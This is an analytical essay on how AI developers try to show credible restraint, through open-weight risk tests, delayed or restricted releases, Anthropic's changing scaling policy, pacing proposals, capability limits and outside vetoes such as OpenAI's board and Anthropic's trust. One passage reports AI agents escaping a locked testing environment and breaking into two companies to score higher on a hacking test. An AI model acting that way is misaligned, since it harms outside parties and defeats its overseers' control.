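In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers tried to measure the danger by retraining gpt-oss as an attacker might, making it as dangerous as they could. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to web browsing, and on "capture the flag" hacking exercises, in which players break into practice systems. OpenAI concluded that even after retraining, the larger gpt-oss model did not reach the level of risk it classes as "High" in either biology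 or hacking. It also found that existing open models nearly matched the retrained version on most of the biology tests, so publishing gpt-oss would give an attacker little new.

This is stronger evidence than a refusal rate because it doesn't depend on the safeguards working. But OpenAI ran the tests on a model it wanted to release, and it could test only the methods known in 2025. If someone later finds a better way to draw dangerous abilities out of gpt-oss, OpenAI cannot recall the model.

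The comparison with existing models also has a weakness when every developer uses it. In Mistral's own figures, two Chinese open models score higher than Large 4 on a test of finding and fixing security flaws, so withholding Large 4 would have denied attackers little. But if each new release makes open models only 5% more dangerous than the last, each developer can truthfully say that it added almost nothing, even though 15 releases will double the danger.

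The two sides can agree about many models. When a release would help attackers little, the case for spreading power is strong. When a model could give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon, the critics are right that good intentions are no safeguard, and a responsible developer should keep the weights even if it loses some trust. Meta seems to accept part of this. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security as well as performance in explaining why Muse Wonder would stay closed. A company acting only out of self-interest would give the same explanation, since it lets the company keep its most valuable model and appear careful.

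### Delayed, restricted and older releases

A developer can also publish a model after a delay. If the income from exclusive access halves every three months as better models appear, a developer that publishes after three weeks gives up about 85% of the model's total income from exclusive access. One that waits six months gives up 25%, and one that waits a year gives up about 6%. Publishing after a long delay therefore costs an opportunist little, though it still frees customers from depending on the developer for that model.

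A short delay can instead improve safety. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security experts and government authorities before it published the weights. This gave outsiders a chance to find problems while Mistral could still fix them. But Mistral kept training the model during those weeks, so tests of the first version alone did not cover the published one.

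Giving selected researchers access to its weights costs a developer less revenue than releasing them publicly. A developer that lets researchers study the weights on its own computers gives up some secrecy and risks embarrassing findings, but it keeps its customers and can end the arrangement. If it sends researchers the files instead, it may lose control of the weights altogether. Meta offered the first Llama weights only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

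A developer that publishes the weights of an older model gives up little beyond the income the model still earns, because most customers will have moved to its successor. The release mainly benefits people who built something on the old model and would otherwise lose access to it when the developer retired it. Researchers can also use the weights to check earlier claims about the model's behaviour. An opportunistic developer could easily make such a release, and might welcome the publicity.

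Any of these policies would bind a developer more firmly if it covered future models. A developer could, for example, give a trustee a copy of each new model at launch, with instructions to publish it after 12 months. The developer would still keep most of the income, but it could not change its mind if a model proved unusually valuable. The trustee would need the power to withhold a dangerous model, and the developer could not be allowed to decide when to use that power.

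## Slower development and deployment

A developer that holds a model back gives up time and revenue but keeps control of the model. In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, writing for CSET, argued that Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot Claude had been a costly signal. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but did not launch it until March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

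### The early Claude and the dispute at OpenAI

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wanted to help policymakers judge AI companies' intentions. They argued that by waiting until a competitor had released a similar product, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. They counted the lost revenue as an instalment cost. In their view, Anthropic accepted it to encourage responsible habits in the industry and did not expect to recover it through a larger market share.

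CSET was less impressed by OpenAI. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a long account of the model's risks and the tests it had run. Researchers found the card useful, but CSET's brief argued that it did little to convince anyone else of OpenAI's caution, because ChatGPT's launch had already pushed competitors to rush out their own chatbots. CSET warns more generally that an actor who sends several signals at once may send contradictory ones.

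Toner was also on OpenAI's board. That November, the New York Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reproached her for the brief. He told colleagues that any criticism from a director carried a lot of weight, and he worried about its effect during a federal investigation of the company. Toner defended the brief as academic work, which she had done in her job at CSET. In a 2024 podcast interview, she said Altman had then lied to other directors to try to remove her. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, over complaints that went well beyond the brief, and Toner left when he returned a few days later.

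The brief's reading of the delay is generous. What a sacrifice shows about an actor's intentions depends on what the actor expected to lose. Anthropic gave up a chance to be first in what became an enormous market, but in the summer of 2022 hardly anyone expected a chatbot to attract as many users as ChatGPT later did. Anthropic was also a small company that might have struggled to find the computing power to serve that many users. And outsiders learned its reasons mainly from its own account, months after the decision.

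### Staged and restricted releases

OpenAI had set a precedent in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only the smallest of its four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published the second version in May, the third in August and the largest in November, after reporting that it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

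OpenAI had no product to sell, so the nine-month delay cost it little revenue. It lost goodwill among researchers, some of whom suspected a publicity stunt. They could check the dates and eventually the model itself, but in February few of them could test whether the largest version was as dangerous as OpenAI feared. In August two young researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a replica they had trained with about $50,000 of computing. After that, withholding the model could no longer do much to prevent misuse.

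OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not launch it until about seven months later. In the meantime, more than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests. The delay cost OpenAI months of sales of what was probably the best model in the world. However, Microsoft revealed on launch day that its search engine, Bing, had already been using a version of GPT-4 for five weeks. The training that taught the model to refuse also made it a better product, so no one outside the company could tell how much of the time had been spent on safety. Outsiders had more to examine than with GPT-2, but OpenAI had chosen the testers and written the system card.

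Anthropic went further on 7 April 2026. According to *The Deferral Trap*, an essay published at the University of Maryland, Anthropic issued a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and said it would not release the model to the public. Mythos was so good at hacking that Anthropic gave access only to selected technology partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could repair their systems before less careful developers had a comparable model.

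This was a larger sacrifice than a few months of testing, because Anthropic had a finished model that many customers would have paid for. The partners could also test whether the model's hacking abilities were real, which made Anthropic's stated reason for withholding it easier to believe. But a developer that withholds a model from the public can still use it internally, including to build the next one, so withholding it doesn't reassure competitors and governments that fear the company is pulling ahead.

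Restricted access soon became common. The Signal (2026), a newsletter, reported in September that Anthropic had released a new model in two versions: Fable 5.1 for general use, and the less restricted Mythos 5.1 for verified researchers in security and the life sciences. Within hours, OpenAI announced that its forthcoming Astra model had crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking, and that it would limit the most dangerous abilities to a vetted group. Restricting access may well protect the public, but once both leading developers did it, the practice no longer helped outsiders tell them apart.

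### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to test all its future models for specified dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon. Each level of capability had a matching set of safeguards against misuse and theft of the weights. If a model reached a level before its safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training more powerful models until those safeguards were ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the clause, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

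The promise set an absolute standard. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that it required the safeguards needed to keep risk at an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. Anthropic loosened the standard in stages, as the table shows.

| Version | On pausing | On what rivals do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Anthropic pauses training if safeguards fall behind | It might loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, and after consulting governments |
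| 2.0 (October 2024) | Anthropic still pauses if it cannot meet the required security standard | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, but would admit the risk and press for regulation |
| 3.0 (February 2026) to 3.4 (July 2026) | Anthropic no longer promises to pause whatever others do | It will follow its strictest recommendations if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so |

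OpenAI added an exit like the one in version 2.0 to its own safety framework in April 2025.

Anthropic's reason, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

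Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. The difference is clearest for AI that can do AI research. Anthropic will consider this threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. It then plans to complete ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, and publish a risk report that an outside expert has reviewed.

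Anthropic's recommendation to the industry is much more demanding than its own commitments. It says a developer should make a strong case that neither a team backed by a major state nor any of the developer's own employees, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises certain work rather than this result, so an outsider could confirm that it had finished a security project without learning whether its models were secure. The company publishes further goals in a "roadmap", which it says are not hard commitments.

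Someone at Anthropic defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The post argues that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did to resist the Sirens, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

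In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic replied that Anthropic's own employees had created the impression by telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He said that when he asked them about an earlier understanding that Anthropic would not push AI capabilities forward, they pointed to the policy as the explicit commitment he should hold the company to.

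The defence reads too much into the early text. Version 1.0 left room for change, but its exception described a reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe, which is far from ordinary competition. The broader exception came a year later. People who joined or supported Anthropic in 2023 because of the promise had reason to think it was stronger than it turned out to be.

Anthropic's argument about competition is more convincing. In Armstrong's model of a race, a leader that holds back can make everyone less safe if several rivals are close behind, as they were by 2026. But Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, when anyone could have made the same argument. Either the company had not thought it through or it expected laws that never came. Either explanation is compatible with sincerity, but also shows that a sincere promise gives little assurance when the company that made it can rewrite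 it.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped believing any developer's safety commitments. He also asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. That may be too harsh on Anthropic, which announced the change before any model had forced it to choose between pausing and breaking its commitment. A company that discovers it will not keep a promise does less damage by saying so early. But because Anthropic made the change before facing that choice, nobody will ever learn whether it would have paused.

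### The proposals of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a hacking test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. A pause in those circumstances is weak evidence of a company's character, because even a careless company would want to stop its agents from attacking other companies.

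A week later, employees of the leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political means of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

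Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI endorsed this aim, saying that the world might at some point need to slow down and that the company hoped to contribute to government-led work. A company gives up nothing by saying this. The employees' signatures are slightly better evidence, since they work inside the companies and many would probably lose money if development slowed. But more than 1,200 people signed, including senior executives, so few can have feared for their jobs.

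Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack might have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Current models are worth studying, so an extra year or two would be valuable. He proposed three steps:

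- Each developer would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

The second and third steps need other people's cooperation, and companies may need the government's help to coordinate without breaking the law. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, and that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all.

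On 30 November Amodei made the plan more specific by outlining a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would allow the government to block the training or release of dangerous models. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

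According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using any model that advanced the frontier to research more capable models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

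Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) summarises it. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman reasoned that people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. But they didn't specify who would decide that a system threatened that control, so their statement is closer to an expression of values than an enforceable promise.

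They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that their essay does not name any outsider who would verify anything.

| Developer | Steps it has taken or promised alone | What it wants all developers to do |
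|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A six-week training delay, a 14-day wait before using new frontier models in AI research, embedded evaluators | Obey a law with mandatory testing, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days and power to block risky training |
| OpenAI | A pause in September, publication of its internal progress figures | Agree on capability limits and prove their safeguards before passing each one |

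The steps in the second column are much better evidence of intentions than those in the third, since an opportunist can safely call for a law or an agreement that it expects others to reject.

Anthropic's own 14-day wait is about a fifth as long as the one it wants the law to impose. Amodei can fairly answer that a long wait is much more dangerous for one company alone than for all of them together. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14 days. He calculates that if six more generations of models would reach a decisive level of capability, the pledge would add at most 84 days, while the legal version would add between 12 and 18 months. Both totals overstate the delay if researchers can make good progress with the previous model while they wait.

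The pledge is better designed than its length suggests, because it restricts the internal use that the Mythos decision left open. A company that wanted to dominate its rivals would value that use. A longer wait would therefore test intentions better than keeping a product off the market, if someone could see what the company's researchers were running.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to go much further. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will require a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed. Gorbachev took the same approach when he paused nuclear testing in 1985, and an AI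 pause would have the same weakness. The United States would keep its research capacity and could resume in a day, and Chinese officials could suspect that the work was continuing in secret.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or trying to shape regulation for its own benefit. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that he made the same charge against Amodei's November plan, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. A leading company could gain from some of the rules. Testing and embedded evaluators take a smaller share of a rich developer's income than of a start-up's, and a general slowdown could keep the current leaders ahead.

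Other parts of the plan count against the charge. If the legal wait, like Anthropic's own, applied only to models that advance the frontier, it would most affect whichever company was ahead. A company with a 90-day lead that had to wait 90 days could lose much of that lead to a competitor that did not have to wait. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two more passages that a company seeking shelter would be unlikely to write. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he does not want compliance with the new law to protect companies from lawsuits. But he supports bills to tighten controls on chips for China, which would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

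Even if Amodei is acting out of self-interest, that would be a poor reason to reject the law. Congress can judge whether mandatory testing would prevent accidents without knowing whether he is sincere. His motives matter more for the steps that only Anthropic controls.

### How to measure a limit

Limits on capability need a measure that all developers can use. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text before the model receives any further training. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Developers usually report the logarithm of this number, called the loss.

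The Rupture Brief gives OpenAI's loss figures, which the company measures on private code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki suggested that developers should not cross a first limit until their methods for monitoring AI behaviour had reached a definite milestone.

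Publishing the figures was itself a small sacrifice for OpenAI. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Anthropic responded in kind on 4 December, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and offered to work on shared measures. The exchange resembles the small steps Schelling recommended for building trust, since each company gave its rival useful information without risking much.

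Kaplan also explained why loss alone would make a poor limit. Each company tests its models on its own code, so losses can't be compared between companies. Loss also doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. The Rupture Brief cites his figures for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability. If developers agreed to limit only loss, they could comply in the first stage of training and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

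An outside body could fix the first problem by testing every model on the same hidden text. The second problem is harder to fix, because a limit that covered reinforcement learning would require testing what finished models can do, and developers can train models for those tests.

### Why a delay is hard to interpret

Companies postpone models for many reasons other than caution. They may lack the computing power to train or serve a model, the product may not be good enough yet, or the marketing department may want a later launch. The delay looks the same to outsiders in every case, and the company has an incentive to attribute it to caution.

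Suppose ordinary problems delay 40 out of every 100 models, whoever builds them. Restrained developers delay half of the other 60 for the sake of safety, and opportunists delay a tenth of those 60 for show. Restrained developers then delay 70 models in 100, and opportunists delay 46. If an observer starts with a 0.5 probability that a developer is restrained, a delay should raise it only to about 0.60. If the observer could rule out the ordinary problems, the same delay would raise it to about 0.83.

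Anthropic's six-week delay shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell what a developer has given up. Amodei wrote that no security incident had caused the delay and that six weeks is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest competitor is three months behind, six weeks is nearly half the lead. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company moved the start of training from November to January, but outsiders had only its word that it would otherwise have been ready in November. The company could also use the spare computing power to serve paying customers, and outsiders could not tell whether it had needed to use it that way.

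Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading 11 days earlier, rose by about 8% in early trading on the news. The rise suggests that investors expected little damage from the delay. It doesn't prove that the delay was harmless, because investors were reacting to the whole essay and the price of a newly listed company moves a great deal. An opportunist would also have welcomed the rise as much as anyone.

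Caution can also help with hiring. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. Those companies, he says, then become much more interested in the practice. This may spread good habits, but it also means that an insincere company would gain recruits from visible caution too. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its competitors about how much recruits care about it.

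Developers can make a delay more informative by ruling out other explanations in advance. A company could show an outsider its training schedule before deciding to change it, say which safety work must be finished before training resumes, and let the outsider confirm that the chips were available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* takes a step towards this by reporting how the company divides its computing power, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. The company plans to let embedded evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures. Evaluators who had seen the original schedule and the idle chips could say whether the next six-week delay was voluntary.

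## Vetoes held by outsiders

An evaluator who has seen a company's training schedule can confirm that a delay was genuine but cannot order one. That takes a veto. Several AI companies have arrangements that look like vetoes, and five questions help to show how much they could stop:

- Who appoints the veto holders, and who can dismiss them?
- What do they know, and can they find out more without management's help?
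- Which decisions does the veto cover?
- Who can amend it or override it?
- Have its holders ever used it against the company's interest?

A single weakness can make an outside veto worthless, even if the rest of its design is sound. Meta's Oversight Board does fairly well on how its members are appointed, but its binding power covers only individual posts, so Meta could change its whole policy without the board's approval.

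An unused veto is hard to judge, because it may be a sham or managers may drop doubtful plans before anyone has to refuse them. Suppose an observer thinks a veto is equally likely to be real or a sham. If a real veto has a 60% chance of producing a public refusal within three years, and a sham has none, three years without a refusal should lower the probability that the veto is real from 50% to about 29%. If managers usually back down first, and the chance of a public refusal is therefore only 20%, the probability should fall only to about 44%.

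### OpenAI's board in 2023

OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, and the directors of its original nonprofit controlled it. On paper, the directors had a very strong veto. They chose their own successors, owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive, as they did with Sam Altman in November 2023.

The directors were badly informed, however. Helen Toner, one of them, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. They also could not make the dismissal last. According to Fortune (2026), nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. The directors reversed the decision within days, and most of those who had voted for it left the board.

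OpenAI's rules didn't let employees or Microsoft overrule the directors, but they could do it anyway because the company was worth little without them. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Anyone assessing a veto therefore has to ask who could make it too damaging to use, as well as who can legally override it. A drastic power, such as dismissing the chief executive, is especially vulnerable to this pressure because using it forces everyone to take sides at once, whereas few employees would resign over a six-week delay to one product.

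The episode is also weak evidence that the board would have stopped a dangerous model. According to Fortune, safety was reportedly part of the reason for the dismissal. But a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development.

### The promise to help a rival

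In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a more drastic concession than any pause. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

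In Armstrong's model of a race, such a promise would make everyone safer if the leader believed it, because the leader would have one fewer rival and could take more precautions. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival shares its values, cares enough about safety and is close enough to success. A company that did not want to stop could decide that every rival fails at least one of these tests. The charter also leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, so an opportunist could have published the same clause without giving anything up.

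The clause would have been a powerful commitment device if OpenAI had let an outside panel decide when its conditions were met. OpenAI could have added a similar arrangement seven years later, when it signed an agreement with California about its new structure. The agreement requires OpenAI to publish the charter, described there as the principles the company will use to pursue its mission, but it gives nobody outside OpenAI the right to invoke the clause.

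### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI's original restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states and could have gone to court to stop it. After a review that lasted more than a year in Delaware, both agreed not to object to a revised plan. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and the nonprofit kept control of it.

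The California Attorney General's (2025) agreement with OpenAI gives the nonprofit's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. But the Delaware conditions, listed in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, require only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the company's board, and allowed a year to arrange this. The nonprofit's other directors can sit on both boards, which leaves them supervising themselves.

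The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee holds the veto. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter at the time of the restructuring, cannot be a director of the company but may attend all its board and committee meetings. The veto is broad, because the committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The text mentions halting releases but not training, so it is less clear that the committee could stop OpenAI from building a model or using one internally.

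The chair receives the information that goes to the company's board. This is much better than learning about a product from Twitter, but the chair will not see anything that managers keep from the directors.

The committee is also easier to weaken than to overrule. The nonprofit must warn the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but it does not need his consent. It must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to surrender its right to appoint the company's directors. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* points out that the attorneys general reserved the right to go to court over disputes. Under California's agreement, disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and the agreement can end only if both sides consent. But it leaves the nonprofit's board a good deal of freedom to give up its own powers.

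Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a harsher critic, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal is a partial exception, but the way it ended supports Weissman's view.

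Private plaintiffs have had less influence than the two states. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued in 2024, claiming that the company had abandoned its charitable purpose, and in March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring before a trial. The attorneys general got their conditions because OpenAI wanted their agreement before it went ahead, so the conditions are weak evidence of OpenAI's motives. In the Japanese experiments, inspections that a company accepted on demand protected people just as well as voluntary inspections did, but improved its reputation much less.

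### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its outside body voluntarily. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety and national security, and rules meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The trustees hold special Class T shares. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that these shares let them elect a growing number of directors. That number has now reached four out of seven.

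When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to describe its structure in a prospectus for investors. The table is based on the first version of that prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), and on *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Claim on profits |
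|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | The seven founders jointly | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

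The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can choose them. Ordinary investors have almost no say, as Anthropic told them. Much of the structure therefore protects the company from its shareholders, but it is less clear how far it restrains the founders.

The trustees appoint one another. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that they serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and must notify a committee of Anthropic's board before choosing a new trustee. One of the four directors they elect also needs a further approval. Reuters found that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee that receives the notice (story carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*). She can comment on a proposed trustee but has no formal power to refuse one.

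The Trust's power over any particular decision is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, and elect directors who might vote to stop a release. A few days before the filing, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal report, reported that the Trust could block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed.

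The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that some of those terms require Anthropic to notify the Trust before it takes certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. These examples concern changes of ownership and control, not ordinary launches.

The same post describes a gap in the Trust's control that the share classes do not show. One of the Trust's directors resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. That left three Trust directors and three others, with the chief executive able to break a tie. The Trust therefore had no board majority for about five months, though the trustees could have restored it by filling the seat.

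People have disagreed for years about how easily others could override the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Anthropic had described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders amend the Trust without the trustees' consent. But loops found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

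After a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Founders and employees also defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, but they had to threaten to destroy the company, whereas at Anthropic they could do it by voting. The founders' need for employee support still offers some protection, because many employees joined out of concern about AI's dangers, and outside investors cannot overrule the trustees in the same way. This protection is weakest when staff and founders agree that a profitable release is safe enough and only the trustees disagree.

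The balance will change if the founders leave. Their special share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven left in their joint company, while the Trust's share has no expiry date. The directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any takeover of the board. An investor who worries about Anthropic's founders might therefore trust the company more in twenty years than now, if the trustees are still independent.

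Nobody outside Anthropic has seen its trustees and founders openly clash over a release. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly (ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026)).

### Evaluators, contracts and laws

A veto held outside the company would be harder for founders and staff to overturn. In the mildest version, the company would need an independent evaluator's approval before releasing each model. Anthropic has agreed to embed evaluators who will observe and report, but it can still release a model over their objections. No leading American developer has given an evaluator the right to block a release.

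If a developer gave an outside evaluator a veto, the choice of evaluator would matter a great deal. Suppose each of three evaluators would independently approve a risky model 30% of the time. A developer that could ask each in turn until one agreed would get approval 66% of the time. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the evaluator, and the developer could pay into a common fund so that no evaluator depended on its goodwill.

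Since 2023, companies in China have needed the internet regulator's approval before offering a chatbot to the public. The review largely concerns political content, so this veto protects the government at least as much as users.

A developer could also sign a contract to pay a penalty if it released a model without approval. OpenAI's agreement with California is the closest existing example, but it doesn't set an amount, so a court would have to decide what the company owed for a breach. A fixed penalty works best for actions that everyone can see. With a $3 billion penalty, a company that launches a product without approval is certain to owe the full amount. But if it secretly uses the model in its own research and has a 20% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is only $600 million.

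The company must also choose a counterparty that it cannot quietly pay to waive the penalty. Schelling saw the risk of such a payment in a bet with one person. A charity with a duty to collect the money would be a better choice than a supplier that wants the company's business.

Legislation is the strongest commitment device available to a company, because the company cannot repeal it and it applies to rivals too. If a government can block training for everyone, a cautious developer no longer has to fear that a careless one will overtake it, at least within the same country. Blocking training also works earlier than blocking a release, which matters because once a model exists, thieves can steal its weights and the developer can use it internally.

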